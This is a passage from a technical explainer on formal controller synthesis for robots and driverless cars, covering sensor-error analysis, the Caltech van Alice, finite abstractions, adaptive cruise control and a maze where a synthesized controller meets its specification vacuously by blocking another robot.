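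In the largest task of the 2009 paper, a robot herds dogs, cats and mice to their meeting places on a floor with 35 regions, using a bone, a piece of yarn and a flute to attract them. With one proposition per region, plus three sensors and three actions, the game would have 2⁴¹ combinations of values. Almost all would be meaningless because they put the robot in several places at once or in none. Kress-Gazit and colleagues instead numbered the regions in binary, which takes six variables and leaves 2¹² = 4,096 combinations.

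In the herding task, synthesis also exposed a conflict in the rules. The original rules required the robot to start herding any dog it sensed unless it was already herding a cat, and any cat unless it was already herding a mouse. They also forbade herding a dog and a cat together. No controller can obey all three rules when a dog and a cat appear at once, so the algorithm produced none, and the rule about cats was changed. A programmer writing the controller by hand might not have noticed the conflict until both animals appeared.

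### When readings are wrong

Suppose the robot searching three rooms takes one reading per move, and each reading is wrong with some fixed probability, independently of the others.

With no target present, two of the four readings in each round take place in room 2. If the sensor gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one in room 2 within 50 rounds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The controller in the table then has no next move. A controller synthesized without the assumption about room 2 would just wait for a step, and so would do better with this sensor although the two are equally correct on paper. (Software that ignores the sensor in room 2 would also solve the problem, by making the assumption true.)

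Missed detections cause a different failure. If the sensor misses a visible target 5 percent of the time, the robot leaves a stationary target after an average of 20 readings. The chance that it stays for 100 readings is about 0.6 percent. With any fixed error rate above zero, the robot will leave such a target with probability 1 over an endless run, so a useful probability for requirements like this one has to refer to a limited period.

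*Probabilistic Analysis of Correctness of High-Level Robot Behavior with Sensor Error* (Johnson and Kress-Gazit, 2011) shows how to calculate such probabilities for synthesized controllers. *Analyzing and revising synthesized controllers for robots with sensing and actuation errors* (Johnson and Kress-Gazit, 2015) extends the analysis to robots that also sometimes fail to move as intended. Johnson and Kress-Gazit's program combines the finished controller with probabilities for changes in the environment, sensor errors and failed moves. Each state of the combined model records what is true, what the sensor reports and where the robot is. For example, a state can represent a robot at a closed door that its sensor reports as open, so the robot tries to drive through. A probabilistic model checker then calculates how likely the robot is to satisfy a given formula.

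In the example, a robot has to keep visiting three places without meeting an adversary that patrols the five regions between them. The synthesized controller has 75 states and never fails if sensing and movement are perfect. The probability that the robot avoids the adversary throughout the period studied is 0.933 with a perfect sensor but unreliable movement, and 0.891 with perfect movement but an unreliable sensor.

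More reliable movement doesn't always make this robot safer. If it can never move, it stays at its starting place and never meets the adversary. As its moves become more reliable, it begins to enter the dangerous regions, so its probability of avoiding the adversary falls at first. That probability rises again only once a move succeeds more than about 40 percent of the time. Sensor errors hardly affect whether the robot reaches all three places. A single number for reliability would hide these differences.

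The program also suggests four kinds of revision:

- a new safety rule that forbids the moves most likely to lead to a violation, such as using a door that often closes
- a restriction on where the robot starts
- the sensor or motion component whose improvement would help most
- a goal to give up

Each kind improved the robot's behaviour in the example. But Johnson and Kress-Gazit warn that a new safety rule can also lead the robot to do something riskier, or make the specification unrealizable, for instance by forbidding the only corridor to a goal. Giving up goals automatically would eventually leave the robot with none, and it would satisfy its specification by doing nothing. Johnson and Kress-Gazit therefore leave the decision to the user.

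The analysis is slow. Finding a safety rule took 475 seconds with five regions for the adversary to patrol and 3,526 seconds with eight. It also needs error probabilities from experiments or simulations, and these can be misleading if errors aren't independent. For example, a classifier that mistakes a poster for the target will probably do so on every visit.

Synthesis methods still commonly assume perfect models. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists this assumption and the amount of computation required among the main obstacles to using synthesis on real robots. One response it describes is to include uncertainty in the specification, using logics whose formulas can limit the probability or risk of a violation.

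### An Atlas humanoid and a quadcopter

Team ViGIR, a group of universities and a robotics company, competed with an Atlas humanoid in the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where robots had to open doors, turn valves and climb over rubble. The team's high-level behaviours were state machines that called ready-made robot skills, and people could assemble these state machines in a graphical editor. The *vigir behavior synthesis* software packages, published with a 2016 paper by Maniatopoulos, Schillinger and colleagues, synthesize such state machines for Atlas from a user's request.

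Synthesis replaced only the top layer. *Collaborative Autonomy Between High-level Behaviors and Human Operators for Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Romay, Kohlbrecher and colleagues, 2016) describes how the system's developers had programmed each skill in Python and built motion-planning software to turn hand movements into joint movements. They had also prepared three-dimensional templates of objects, with information on how to grasp and use them. During a task, a human operator looked at the sensor data, recognized an object such as a valve, and placed the matching template over it. In the search robot example, this corresponds to a person deciding when s is true.

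Later work has automated more of the translation into logic. *Automatic encoding and repair of reactive high-level tasks with learned abstract representations* (Pacheck, James and colleagues, 2023) starts from a set of skills and derives both the symbols and the LTL formulas that describe what the robot can do. Likewise, in *INPROVF* (2025), the user specifies only the task, and a program writes constraints such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

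Conner, Luzier and colleagues flew a quadcopter with the most complete recent system, an open-source pipeline described in *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026). Conner's code had also supplied the continuous controllers for the 2007 search robot. In the pipeline, each skill reports an outcome, such as "completed" or "failure", which the strategy treats as an input, like a sensor reading. If a move fails, the robot can retry it or do something else. But the proof doesn't cover the skill's own software, so it can't guarantee that a report of "completed" is true. Users still have to write a file that says what each skill requires and changes, as well as the rules of the task.

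Conner and colleagues compared ways of writing the specification in six settings, including a coffee machine, a river-crossing puzzle and a simulated robot that fetches food. Synthesis was usually faster when they numbered the skills, much as the herding example numbered its regions, instead of giving each skill its own proposition. Numbering didn't reliably make the controllers smaller.

How the specification handled retries mattered more. A skill that fails every time can block any task, so some assumption or goal has to account for failure. One tested formulation assumes that retries don't fail forever and uses extra memory to track unfinished actions. It could produce strategies that were formally correct but entered a loop from which the robot could no longer reach its goal. The pipeline therefore searches each finished strategy for such loops and doesn't build the robot's program if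 it finds one.

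## A driverless car: the cost of a finite model of the road

For the search robot, a floor plan was almost enough to determine the possible moves, because the robot could stop or turn anywhere. A car's ability to stop before the next junction, or turn there, also depends on its speed. A finite model of a car therefore needs states for speed as well as position, and the number of states grows quickly. A group at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) worked on this problem after its driverless vehicle failed a test in traffic.

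### What went wrong with Alice

The vehicle, a converted Ford van called Alice, was Caltech's entry in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles on streets with live traffic. About 25 programs ran on it at once. Before the race, each vehicle had to take three tests. One covered basic navigation and parking, and another covered right of way at intersections and U-turns at roadblocks. In the third, the vehicle had to turn left repeatedly into a stream of 10 to 12 cars with human drivers.

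*Formal Methods for Design and Verification of Embedded Control Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, 2010) reports that Alice did reasonably well in the first two tests, although it ran out of time in the one with the roadblock. In both attempts at the merging test, it behaved unsafely and nearly caused a collision. It got stuck at the corner of a sharp turn, stuttering in the middle of an intersection. The team's final report, *Sensing, Navigation and Reasoning Technologies for the DARPA Urban Challenge* (Burdick, duToit and colleagues), gives the merging tests as the reason Alice did not qualify for the race.

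The team traced the stuttering to three parts of the software:

- The path planner, which reacted relatively slowly, produced a series of points for the van to follow.
- The obstacle avoidance system braked sharply if the van came too close to an obstacle or strayed too far from the planned path.
- The low-level controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed, to protect the steering.

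When Alice accelerated from a low speed into a sharp left turn, the steering limit kept it from following the path. The obstacle avoidance system then braked, which left the van moving slowly again with a sharp turn ahead. Each part worked as its designers intended. The fault occurred only under a particular combination of circumstances, which had not come up in thousands of hours of simulation and more than 300 miles of driving.

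Wongpiromsarn concludes that the planner must account for the controller's limits. One way is to work out which paths the controller can follow. In *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues derived geometric conditions on a path that guarantee Alice stays within a fixed distance of it. The other way is to synthesize a planner that can choose only moves the controller can carry out.

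### Dividing the road and the speeds into cells

A finite abstraction is a finite-state model of a continuous system, built so that a controller for the model also works on the system. In *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning for Dynamical Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray describe a program that builds one. The program first divides the possible positions and speeds into cells, so that each proposition in the specification is either true throughout a cell or false throughout it. For example, if "in the right lane" is a proposition, no cell can cross the lane boundary.

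The program must then determine which cells the car can be steered between. For example, a toy car might move along a line divided into cells from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on. At each step the car can move up to 1 in either direction, and the wind shifts it by up to 0.2 either way. From 0.5, the car can aim for 1.5 and will land between 1.3 and 1.7, which is in the next cell. From 0.1, it can aim no further than 1.1, and the wind may leave it at 0.9. One step is therefore guaranteed to reach the next cell only if the car starts at 0.2 or beyond.

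The program can fix this by allowing several steps for one transition, or by splitting the cell at 0.2 and recording the transition only for the right-hand part. The Caltech program does both. For each pair of cells, it computes the starting points from which the car can reach the second cell within a fixed number of steps. If these cover only part of the first cell, it splits that cell. It stops when further splits would produce cells below a minimum size. Finer cells don't always help. If the wind could move the car by up to 0.6 in either direction, the car's landing place would vary by 1.2, and no cell of width 1 could be a guaranteed target.

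A controller for the cells works on the car if, for every transition in the model, the car can get from any point in the first cell to the second in finite time without entering a third, whatever the disturbance. This is the condition that applied to the search robot's moves, with the added requirement that it hold under every disturbance. The first version of the method left disturbances out, and Wongpiromsarn's thesis added them. As with the search robot, a transition has no fixed duration, so the specification may not use the operator X.

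The condition does not require the model to include every move the car can make, so an unrealizable specification might just mean that the cells are too coarse. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues suggest starting with large cells and refining them until the specification becomes realizable, but if no controller exists, refinement will not produce one.

### Twenty cells in twelve dimensions

If d variables describe the car and each is divided into k intervals, the model has kᵈ cells. A point moving in a plane has two coordinates and two speeds, so 20 intervals per variable give 20⁴ = 160,000 cells. A rigid body in space has twelve variables, for its position, orientation and their rates of change, which give 20¹², or about 4 × 10¹⁵, cells at the same resolution. Storing one byte per cell would take about four petabytes, and halving the width of the intervals would multiply the number of cells by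 4,096. Decision diagrams can sometimes store sets of cells compactly, but a program must still compute the transitions between cells first.

Traffic further increases the number of states. In the example that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues solved, the road has two lanes and L sections. The car has 242 possible states per section, and each section of each lane may contain an obstacle, so there are up to 242 × L × 2²ᴸ states. For a road of 30 sections, that is about 8 × 10²¹, nearly all of it due to obstacles far from the car.

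### Planning two sections ahead

A driver on a long road doesn't need a plan for every obstacle that might appear at the far end. Control engineers have long used this idea in receding-horizon control, where the controller computes a plan for the near future, carries out the beginning of it, and then plans again. If engineers apply this method carelessly to a temporal specification, the car might circle forever between short-term goals, or a plan might end in a situation from which every continuation leads to a crash.

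The method of Wongpiromsarn and colleagues rules out both:

1. The engineer sorts the states into sets W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, where W₀ contains the goal and a lower number means closer to it. On the road, Wⱼ contains the states in which the car has j sections left.
2. Each set gets a short-term goal closer to the end, such as the set two sections further on.
3. The engineer looks for an invariant Φ, a condition that is true at the start and that every short plan has to preserve.
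4. For each set Wⱼ, the synthesis tool solves a small game that involves only the nearby part of the road:

(in Wⱼ ∧ Φ ∧ G assumptions) → (G safety ∧ F(in Wⱼ₋₂) ∧ G Φ)

5. The car runs the controller for its current set. As soon as it enters a lower-numbered set, it switches to that set's controller.

The formula outlines the correctness proof. Every controller keeps the car safe while it runs. Φ holds at every switch, so the next controller starts in a state it was built for. The set number drops with each switch, and there are finitely many sets, so the car reaches the goal.

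Wongpiromsarn and colleagues find Φ iteratively, starting with one that excludes nothing. If one of the small games is unrealizable, the tool returns a starting state from which the environment wins, and they exclude states of that kind and try again. Their final Φ excludes, for instance, states in which the car's lane is blocked in both its current section and the next, and the car can't leave that lane at the next step.

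### A two-lane road

In the example, the car has to reach the end of the road without hitting an obstacle, and it must stay in the right lane unless an obstacle blocks it. The specification assumes that obstacles don't appear right in front of the car, that an obstacle in the right lane doesn't vanish while the car is beside it, and that no section has both lanes blocked.

Synthesis with a horizon of two sections took 1,230 seconds and produced a controller with 2,845 states. The tool generated 96,796 states in the process, and the computer, which had 4 GB of memory, usually crashed at about 97,500. Two sections was therefore the longest horizon the computer could handle. The receding horizon let the simulated car drive 30 sections, whereas synthesis for the whole road at once would have failed on any road longer than three.

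The car stayed close to the line between the lanes even when the road was clear. It could accelerate sideways only slowly, so it had to stay near the line in case an obstacle appeared. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that keeping it in the middle of the lane would take another formula and smaller cells.

Unlike Alice, this car is a point that can accelerate in any direction. It has no steering limit, so the fault that stopped Alice cannot occur in the model. Including that fault would add dimensions to the model for at least the van's heading and the angle of its wheels. The assumption that one lane is always free also excludes the roadblock from Alice's qualifying test. A car that has to turn round moves away from its goal, and an order based on the remaining distance doesn't allow for that, so the engineer would have to find another order, if one exists. A later paper by Wongpiromsarn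 extends the traffic rules to passing, merging and precedence at intersections.

The method is also incomplete. A specification may be realizable even when some of its small games are not, for example because the car has to prepare for something three sections ahead. A longer horizon can help, but it makes the games larger. The textbook *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) therefore presents the method as a partial remedy for the growth in states, under conditions that are sufficient for correctness. *Receding Horizon Temporal Logic Planning* (Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Murray, 2010), the fuller version of the work, divides the task among a goal generator that picks the next short-term goal, a trajectory planner, and a continuous controller.

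### Cruise control with and without a grid

Adaptive cruise control is a smaller problem and much closer to production. It keeps a car at the speed the driver has set, or at a safe distance behind a slower car. In *Correct-By-Construction Adaptive Cruise Control*, Nilsson, Hussien and colleagues (2016) turned the requirements of an international standard into LTL and synthesized controllers both with and without a grid.

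The system has two modes, one for holding the set speed and one for holding the gap. For each mode, M means that the mode is active, S that the car is safe, and T that it has reached its target. The specification then says

G(M → S) ∧ G(G M → F G T)

The second half requires the car to reach its target and stay there if the mode never changes again. If the modes keep alternating, neither this half nor the standard requires anything. In gap mode, safety means always staying at least one second behind the car in front. The force on the wheels must also stay within limits chosen for comfort, which allow the car to brake at up to 0.3 g.

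Writing the formula exposed an ambiguity in the word "maintain". If maintaining a speed of 25 m/s only means not exceeding it, a car that stands still complies. Nilsson and colleagues tried both this reading and a stricter one, in which the speed must stay within 1 m/s of the target.

Only three variables matter: the car's speed, its distance from the car in front, and that car's speed. The first method used a grid with a spacing of 0.5 for each variable, or about 1.2 million points. Computing the transitions took 70 hours, and solving the game took another 18 hours.

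The second method took 1 minute and 50 seconds on the same type of computer, nearly 3,000 times less than the first. It represents sets of states as solid shapes with flat faces, defined by linear inequalities. To find the states from which the car can stay safe forever, it uses the same kind of fixed-point calculation as for a finite game, repeatedly removing states from which some behaviour of the car in front could force the car out of the set. This calculation requires linear equations of motion, but air resistance grows with the square of the speed. Nilsson and colleagues replaced the air resistance term with a linear approximation and held back enough engine force to make up the difference, so the proof still covers the nonlinear equations.

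In a commercial simulator whose car model has more than 30 continuous variables, both controllers stayed within all the limits when another car cut in 30 metres ahead and slowed down. This is good evidence that three variables were enough, but the proof covers only the simple model.

The main version of the proof also assumes that the car in front never drives faster than 20 m/s and never brakes harder than about 1 m/s², which is gentle. When Nilsson and colleagues allowed speeds up to 35 m/s and braking up to 3 m/s², the controller could guarantee safety from fewer situations. If a slow car cuts in directly ahead of a fast one, no controller can prevent a collision. But the calculation shows exactly where the guarantee ends, so an engineer knows when an emergency braking system has to take over.

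A related method uses a barrier function instead of computing the whole safe set. The function's value, B, is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. The controller may choose any input that keeps the rate of change of B at or above −αB, for some positive constant α, so B can shrink towards zero but never reach it. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016) applies this to both driving functions at once. At each moment the controller solves a small optimization problem, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary controller needs. The method scales better than a grid, but somebody has to find a suitable B, and a barrier by itself guarantees only safety and can't express a requirement that the car eventually reach a destination.

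### Synthesis with unbounded numbers

Recent synthesis tools keep the full temporal logic and let the variables be numbers of any size. A finite grid can't cover such a system, and the synthesis problem is undecidable, so a tool may run forever on some specifications.

*sweap* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman, 2026) presents a tool that records only whether certain conditions are true, such as x ≤ 0, x ≤ 4 and x ≤ 10. These three divide the number line into four intervals, which two bits can represent. The tool passes the resulting finite game to one of the competition solvers, Strix or SemML. If the solver finds a controller, that controller also works for the original system. If the solver finds a counterstrategy, the tool checks whether the environment could really carry it out. If not, the tool adds conditions or facts that exclude the error and tries again.

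Earlier tools of this type had trouble with progress. Adding 1 repeatedly will eventually take x past any limit, but a model that records only x's interval allows x to stay there forever. Excluding one more step at a time never solves this. Azzopardi and colleagues therefore include from the start the general fact that a number that keeps increasing, without similar decreases, must leave its interval.

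In one example, the controller has to bring a counter y down to zero. It can lower y by one only when a second counter x is at zero, and each time it does, the environment resets x to an arbitrary number. Nobody can say in advance how long this will take, but it always ends, and the tool finds the controller. On benchmarks from the literature, the tool outperforms its main competitor.

Maderbacher and Bloem (2025), in *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis*, study a problem closer to that of the long road, in which a robot on a track must keep visiting both ends while the wind may push it one step either way. They want one controller that works for tracks of every length. Their tool synthesizes controllers for a few short tracks, compares them, and generalizes them into a single controller with the length as a variable. It then tries to prove that this controller works for every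 length. If the proof fails for some length, the tool adds that length to its examples and repeats.

The resulting robot heads for one end and waits whenever another step could carry it past that end. Its distance from the end never grows, and it shrinks whenever the wind blows that way, which by assumption happens again and again. Like the receding-horizon method, the proof uses an invariant and a measure of progress, but here the program finds both. The proof also covers every length. The Verilog designs that language models wrote for any number of clients had passed checks only for individual numbers.

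Neither tool is ready to replace the grid for a car. Both work with linear arithmetic, and their examples have only a few variables and no realistic vehicle dynamics.

### Proofs and miles driven

The companies that run driverless taxis in 2026 support their safety claims mainly with statistics. They compare their cars' crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers on similar roads.

How many miles this takes depends on how rare the event is. If a failure occurs at random with a rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn), which falls below 5 percent once λn exceeds 3. Alice's 300 miles without the stuttering could therefore rule out only a rate above one in 100 miles, with 95 percent confidence, and only for the same mix of driving. In the merging test, sharp left turns from a low speed came up constantly, and Alice failed both times. To show that fatal crashes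 are no more common than one in 100 million miles, roughly the human rate in the United States, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one. Injury crashes are far more frequent, so evidence about them accumulates sooner. After a major software update, it is unclear how much the earlier miles still count.

A synthesized guarantee covers every combination of circumstances in the model, however rare, before the car is driven. For a fault like Alice's, where known parts interact badly, a proof is better than testing if the model includes the steering limit. Nilsson and colleagues argue that testing can then focus on whether the model is accurate and whether the specification captures what people want.

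Much of a driverless taxi's software consists of learned components that recognize other road users and predict what they will do, and no one has a formula for what counts as a pedestrian. A proof about the planner covers only what happens after recognition and prediction, and even a safety layer that overrides a learned driving policy needs correct information about the surroundings. The crash rate, by contrast, includes the effects of misread sensors, worn brakes and drivers who cut in too close, whether or not anyone modeled them.

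## A maze robot that wins by blocking its neighbour

When two robots share a narrow passage, one can block the other and so make an assumption about the other's behaviour false, whereas a driverless car has little influence on how hard the driver in front brakes. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a small maze for which the synthesis tool Slugs returned a formally correct controller that never does its job.

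### Six cells and one passage

The maze has three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the only way between rows is through the middle column.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | robot's goal | passage | neighbour's goal |
| Lower | neighbour's goal and starting place | passage | robot's goal and starting place |

At each step the neighbour moves first, by at most one cell. The robot sees where the neighbour is and then moves. Neither can enter an occupied cell.

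The robot has to visit both its corners again and again. It can't do this against an arbitrary neighbour, which could stop in the passage forever. The specification therefore assumes that the neighbour keeps visiting its own two corners:

(GF n_LL ∧ GF n_UR) → (GF r_UL ∧ GF r_LR)

Here n_LL means that the neighbour is in the lower left, r_UL that the robot is in the upper left, and so on.

A controller can satisfy this by waiting. It keeps the robot in the lower right until the neighbour has gone to the upper row, then moves it to the lower middle. The robot waits there until the neighbour reaches the upper right, which by assumption eventually happens, and then goes up through the passage and into the upper left. The return trip works the same way.

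The controller from Slugs starts out like the patient one:

| Step | Neighbour | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves to the lower middle | stays in the lower right |
| 2 | moves to the upper middle | moves to the lower middle |
| 3 | goes anywhere in the upper row | moves to the lower left |
| From 4 on | goes anywhere it can | stays in the lower left forever |

If the neighbour doesn't move at step 1, the robot goes to the lower middle and stays there. The neighbour is then stuck in its corner, with a wall above it and the robot beside it. In both cases the neighbour can no longer reach one of its corners, and the robot never visits the upper left.

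### Why the controller counts as correct

Every run of this controller satisfies the formula, because the neighbour stops visiting one of its corners. This makes the left side of the implication false, so the implication is true whatever the robot does. Slugs is working correctly, and a model checker would approve its controller. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare this to a coach who promises the team's owners a win as long as no player gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring a player shortly before the end.

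The strict reading of GR(1) doesn't prevent this, because a robot that stands still breaks no safety condition. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues show where the strict reading helps and where it doesn't, using an arbiter with one client. They assume that the client makes infinitely many requests but never repeats a request before it gets a grant. If the arbiter never gives a grant, the client can't satisfy both assumptions. The strict reading rules out withholding grants in this way if the arbiter must respond at the next step, because the arbiter breaks its guarantee before the client breaks an assumption. If the arbiter only has to respond eventually, the strict reading still allows it to withhold grants.

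The usual algorithm also doesn't favour a controller that reaches the goal over one that blocks the neighbour. In a single round of computing the winning region, it can add both positions from which the robot can lock the neighbour out and positions from which the robot can still reach its goal. The strategy depends on the order of these rounds, so it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of position. Blocking also needs less memory. The controller from Slugs has 10 states, while one that reaches the goal has 46.

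Under the implication, a run in which the assumption and the guarantee both fail is no worse than a run in which both hold. For components that are supposed to work together, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues propose ranking a run where both fail as the worst outcome, below even a run in which the neighbour reaches its corners and the robot doesn't.

### Leaving the neighbour a way to its goals

Majumdar and colleagues keep the formula but also require the controller to be non-conflicting. After every finite history that can occur with this controller, there must be some infinite continuation, with the same controller, in which all the environment's recurrence assumptions hold. Let L be the set of infinite runs the controller can produce, A the set of runs that satisfy those assumptions, and pfx the set of finite beginnings. The requirement is then

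pfx(L) = pfx(L ∩ A)

The controller from Slugs fails because once the robot has parked, the neighbour can no longer keep visiting both its corners. The patient controller passes because it always leaves the neighbour a route to its next corner. If the neighbour uses these routes, the left side of the implication is true, so the robot has to reach its corners too.

No LTL formula can express this requirement, because an LTL formula is true or false of a single run. Consider two controllers that both keep the robot in the lower right as long as the neighbour stays in the lower row. When the neighbour goes up, the first keeps out of its way and the second parks the robot in the lower left. If the neighbour never leaves its starting place, both controllers produce the same run, even though only the first is non-conflicting. They differ only in what they would do if the neighbour moved, and that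 run doesn't show it. A branching-time logic can express such requirements, with formulas such as AG EF p, which means that from every reachable state some path leads to a state where p holds.

The algorithm therefore can't handle the requirement by changing the winning condition. Instead, it changes how it computes the winning region. For a single assumption GF p and a single guarantee GF q, it adds a fourth level to the three-fold fixed point used for the bus arbiter:

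νZ. μY. νX. μW. (q ∩ Cpre(Z)) ∪ Cpre(Y) ∪ (¬p ∩ CondPre(W, X ∩ ¬p))

Apart from the extra level, the only new part is the last one, which covers positions where the controller waits while p is false. The usual formula has ¬p ∩ Cpre(X) there, which lets the robot stay in X forever. CondPre instead requires that some move leads into W, and that the controller can ensure the next position is either in W or in the part of X where p is false.

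W starts empty and grows, so every position in it has a finite path to the goal q, or to a position from which the controller can make progress towards q. On each of the robot's turns, the controller has to take a step along such a path. The neighbour may leave the path and prolong the wait, but only as long as p stays false. A robot can't stay in the lower left under this rule, because it would run out of shorter paths without reaching its goal.

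This guarantees a non-conflicting controller if every run that satisfies the robot's goals also satisfies the neighbour's. The maze doesn't meet this condition, because the neighbour could stand in the upper right while the robot goes back and forth. Adding the neighbour's corners to the goals on the right side of the implication fixes this. The meaning stays the same, because "if A, then G" is true in exactly the same runs as "if A, then G and A". But the algorithm now also has to plan for the neighbour's visits.

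A program that reuses earlier results needs about n^⌈d/2⌉ iterations in the worst case for d alternating loops over n positions, so adding a fourth loop to three leaves the bound at about n². As before, this figure is multiplied by the number of assumptions and the number of guarantees. The bound counts symbolic steps, but for a program that lists positions one by one, the new algorithm is worse in theory than the usual one.

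### Ten times slower, but it does the job

Majumdar and colleagues added the new algorithm to Slugs and ran both versions on larger mazes. In the taller mazes, each additional row adds one goal for each robot. The wider mazes still have only two goals per robot and a single passage in the middle.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Usual algorithm: states | Usual algorithm: time | New algorithm: states | New algorithm: time |
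|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | under 1 s | 2,144 | 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

The usual algorithm returned a blocking controller for all of these mazes, so its speed and small controllers are of little use. For a fairer comparison, Majumdar and colleagues let the neighbour move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so that the robot could no longer win by blocking. In the maze with 20 rows, the usual algorithm then took 37 seconds and produced a controller with 3,926 states, while the new one took 163 seconds and produced a controller with 6,000 states. Most of the earlier difference in size therefore arose because blocking controllers are simple, but the new algorithm was still more than four times slower.

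These figures all come from one family of mazes. The only other tests were three benchmarks without liveness assumptions, on which both algorithms found the same strategies in almost the same time. It is still unknown how much time the fourth loop would add for something like the bus arbiter.

A non-conflicting controller may also leave the neighbour only one route. While the robot waits in the lower middle, the neighbour can go on to the upper right but can't return to the lower left. If it first had to recharge its battery there, it would be stuck. Majumdar and colleagues concede that their method assumes a "maximally flexible" environment, one that can use whatever route the controller leaves open.

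### Other ways to rule out blocking

In the published version of their paper, Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem had independently solved the same problem for robot missions in 2015. Other researchers have taken different approaches, some of which start with the specification.

Klein's thesis *Topics in Formal Synthesis and Modeling* (2011), which includes work with Pnueli, calls an environment well-separated if no controller can force it to violate its specification. An engineer can test for this by solving a modified GR(1) game in which the controller ignores its own goals and tries only to make the environment's assumptions fail. The maze robot can always do this, so the maze specification is not well-separated. If a specification passes the test, the usual algorithm is good enough, because no controller can win by forcing an assumption to fail. The test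 only detects the problem, so the engineer still has to find better assumptions.

Some specifications allow a controller to force the environment to violate their assumptions. Maoz and Ringert (2016) examined 79 specifications in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* and describe this problem as common. Their tool shows how a controller could force the violation and finds a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem.

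*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) presents faster ways to detect non-well-separated specifications. It also shows how to synthesize "kind controllers", which never prevent the environment from satisfying its assumptions, even when the specification would allow them to. An engineer can therefore get such a controller without first repairing the specification.

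Three other methods work for more general specifications than GR(1), but they make less use of its cheaper algorithms.

In an obliging game, the controller must meet its guarantee against every environment and also leave the environment a way to meet its own goals, so the guarantee doesn't depend on any assumption. But such games are harder to win, and the maze robot can't win this one because the neighbour may stand in the passage forever.

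Cooperative synthesis first looks for a controller that enforces both the assumption and the guarantee. No such controller exists for the maze, again because the neighbour may stand still. The method then weakens this requirement until it finds a controller that succeeds if the environment cooperates in a suitable way. This can produce the best available compromise, but the amount of cooperation needed varies between specifications, and the engineer has to check whether the real environment will provide it.

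Assume-admissible synthesis assumes that each side pursues its own goals sensibly. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every opponent that the other succeeds against, and against at least one more. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Parking is not admissible for a robot whose goal is to visit its own corners, because the parked robot never succeeds, whereas the patient one succeeds with a cooperative neighbour. But this method requires solving two synthesis problems, one for each side. It also assumes more about the neighbour than Majumdar and colleagues, who assume only that it reaches its goals if nobody prevents it.

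An engineer responsible for both robots can synthesize their controllers together. If the only requirement is that they succeed together, each controller may depend on details of the other and fail when someone replaces its partner. Assume-guarantee synthesis therefore requires each controller to work with any partner that meets the partner's own specification. This requirement can be impossible to meet, as in an example from Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues. Process 1 must send a signal infinitely often but never twice in a row. Process 2 must repeat each signal one step later and must never be silent for two steps in a row. The two can succeed together if process 1 signals every second step. But process 1 would also meet its specification by signalling every third step, and then process 2 could not meet both of its requirements. The problem therefore has no assume-guarantee solution.

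### What may count as an assumption

In *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) ask what may count as an assumption about an environment. In one example, a car must drive to another city, assuming it doesn't crash. The controller can satisfy this implication by driving into a wall, which makes the assumption false. The environment can't guarantee that the car won't crash, because that depends partly on the controller.

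An obvious remedy is to allow only assumptions that the environment can enforce whatever the controller does. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls these assumptions ensurable and describes them as those that no controller strategy can falsify. The two descriptions are equivalent for LTL, because either the environment has a strategy that enforces the assumption or the controller has one that falsifies it.

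Aminof and colleagues show that this isn't quite enough. Suppose the controller sets x, the environment sets y, and the assumption is F x → G y. The environment can enforce it by always keeping y true. But the assumption also holds in a run where x and y are always false. An environment that had to guarantee the assumption would never let y be false, because x might become true later. The assumption therefore allows runs that no such environment would produce.

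Finite histories fall into three kinds. A history is winning if the environment can still enforce the assumption from there, losing if no continuation satisfies it, and pending if some continuation does but the environment needs the controller's help. An assumption is proper if some run satisfies it and no history is pending. For ordinary synthesis, in which the controller sees every input, it is enough that the environment can enforce the assumption. Properness is a stricter condition that matters in more complicated settings, for example when some inputs are hidden. Checking whether an LTL formula is proper takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as synthesis does.

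The maze's assumption fails even the simpler test. From every position, the robot can either stop the neighbour from visiting both its corners again and again or step aside and let it through, so every history is pending. On this view the assumption is illegitimate, whereas Majumdar and colleagues accept it and restrict the robot instead.

Rejecting it may seem harsh, because nobody can promise to reach a place that someone else may occupy. But the assumption as written does leave out an important condition, that the robot isn't in the way. The engineer could add it. Let f mean that the robot is outside its own two corners, and assume

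GF(n_LL ∨ f) ∧ GF(n_UR ∨ f)

If the robot stays in one of its corners, the neighbour has to keep visiting its own. If the robot is outside its corners again and again, the assumption holds anyway. The neighbour can always make the assumption true, because the passage is free whenever the robot stays in one of its corners. Parking in the passage or in the neighbour's corner now also makes the assumption true, so the robot gains nothing by blocking.

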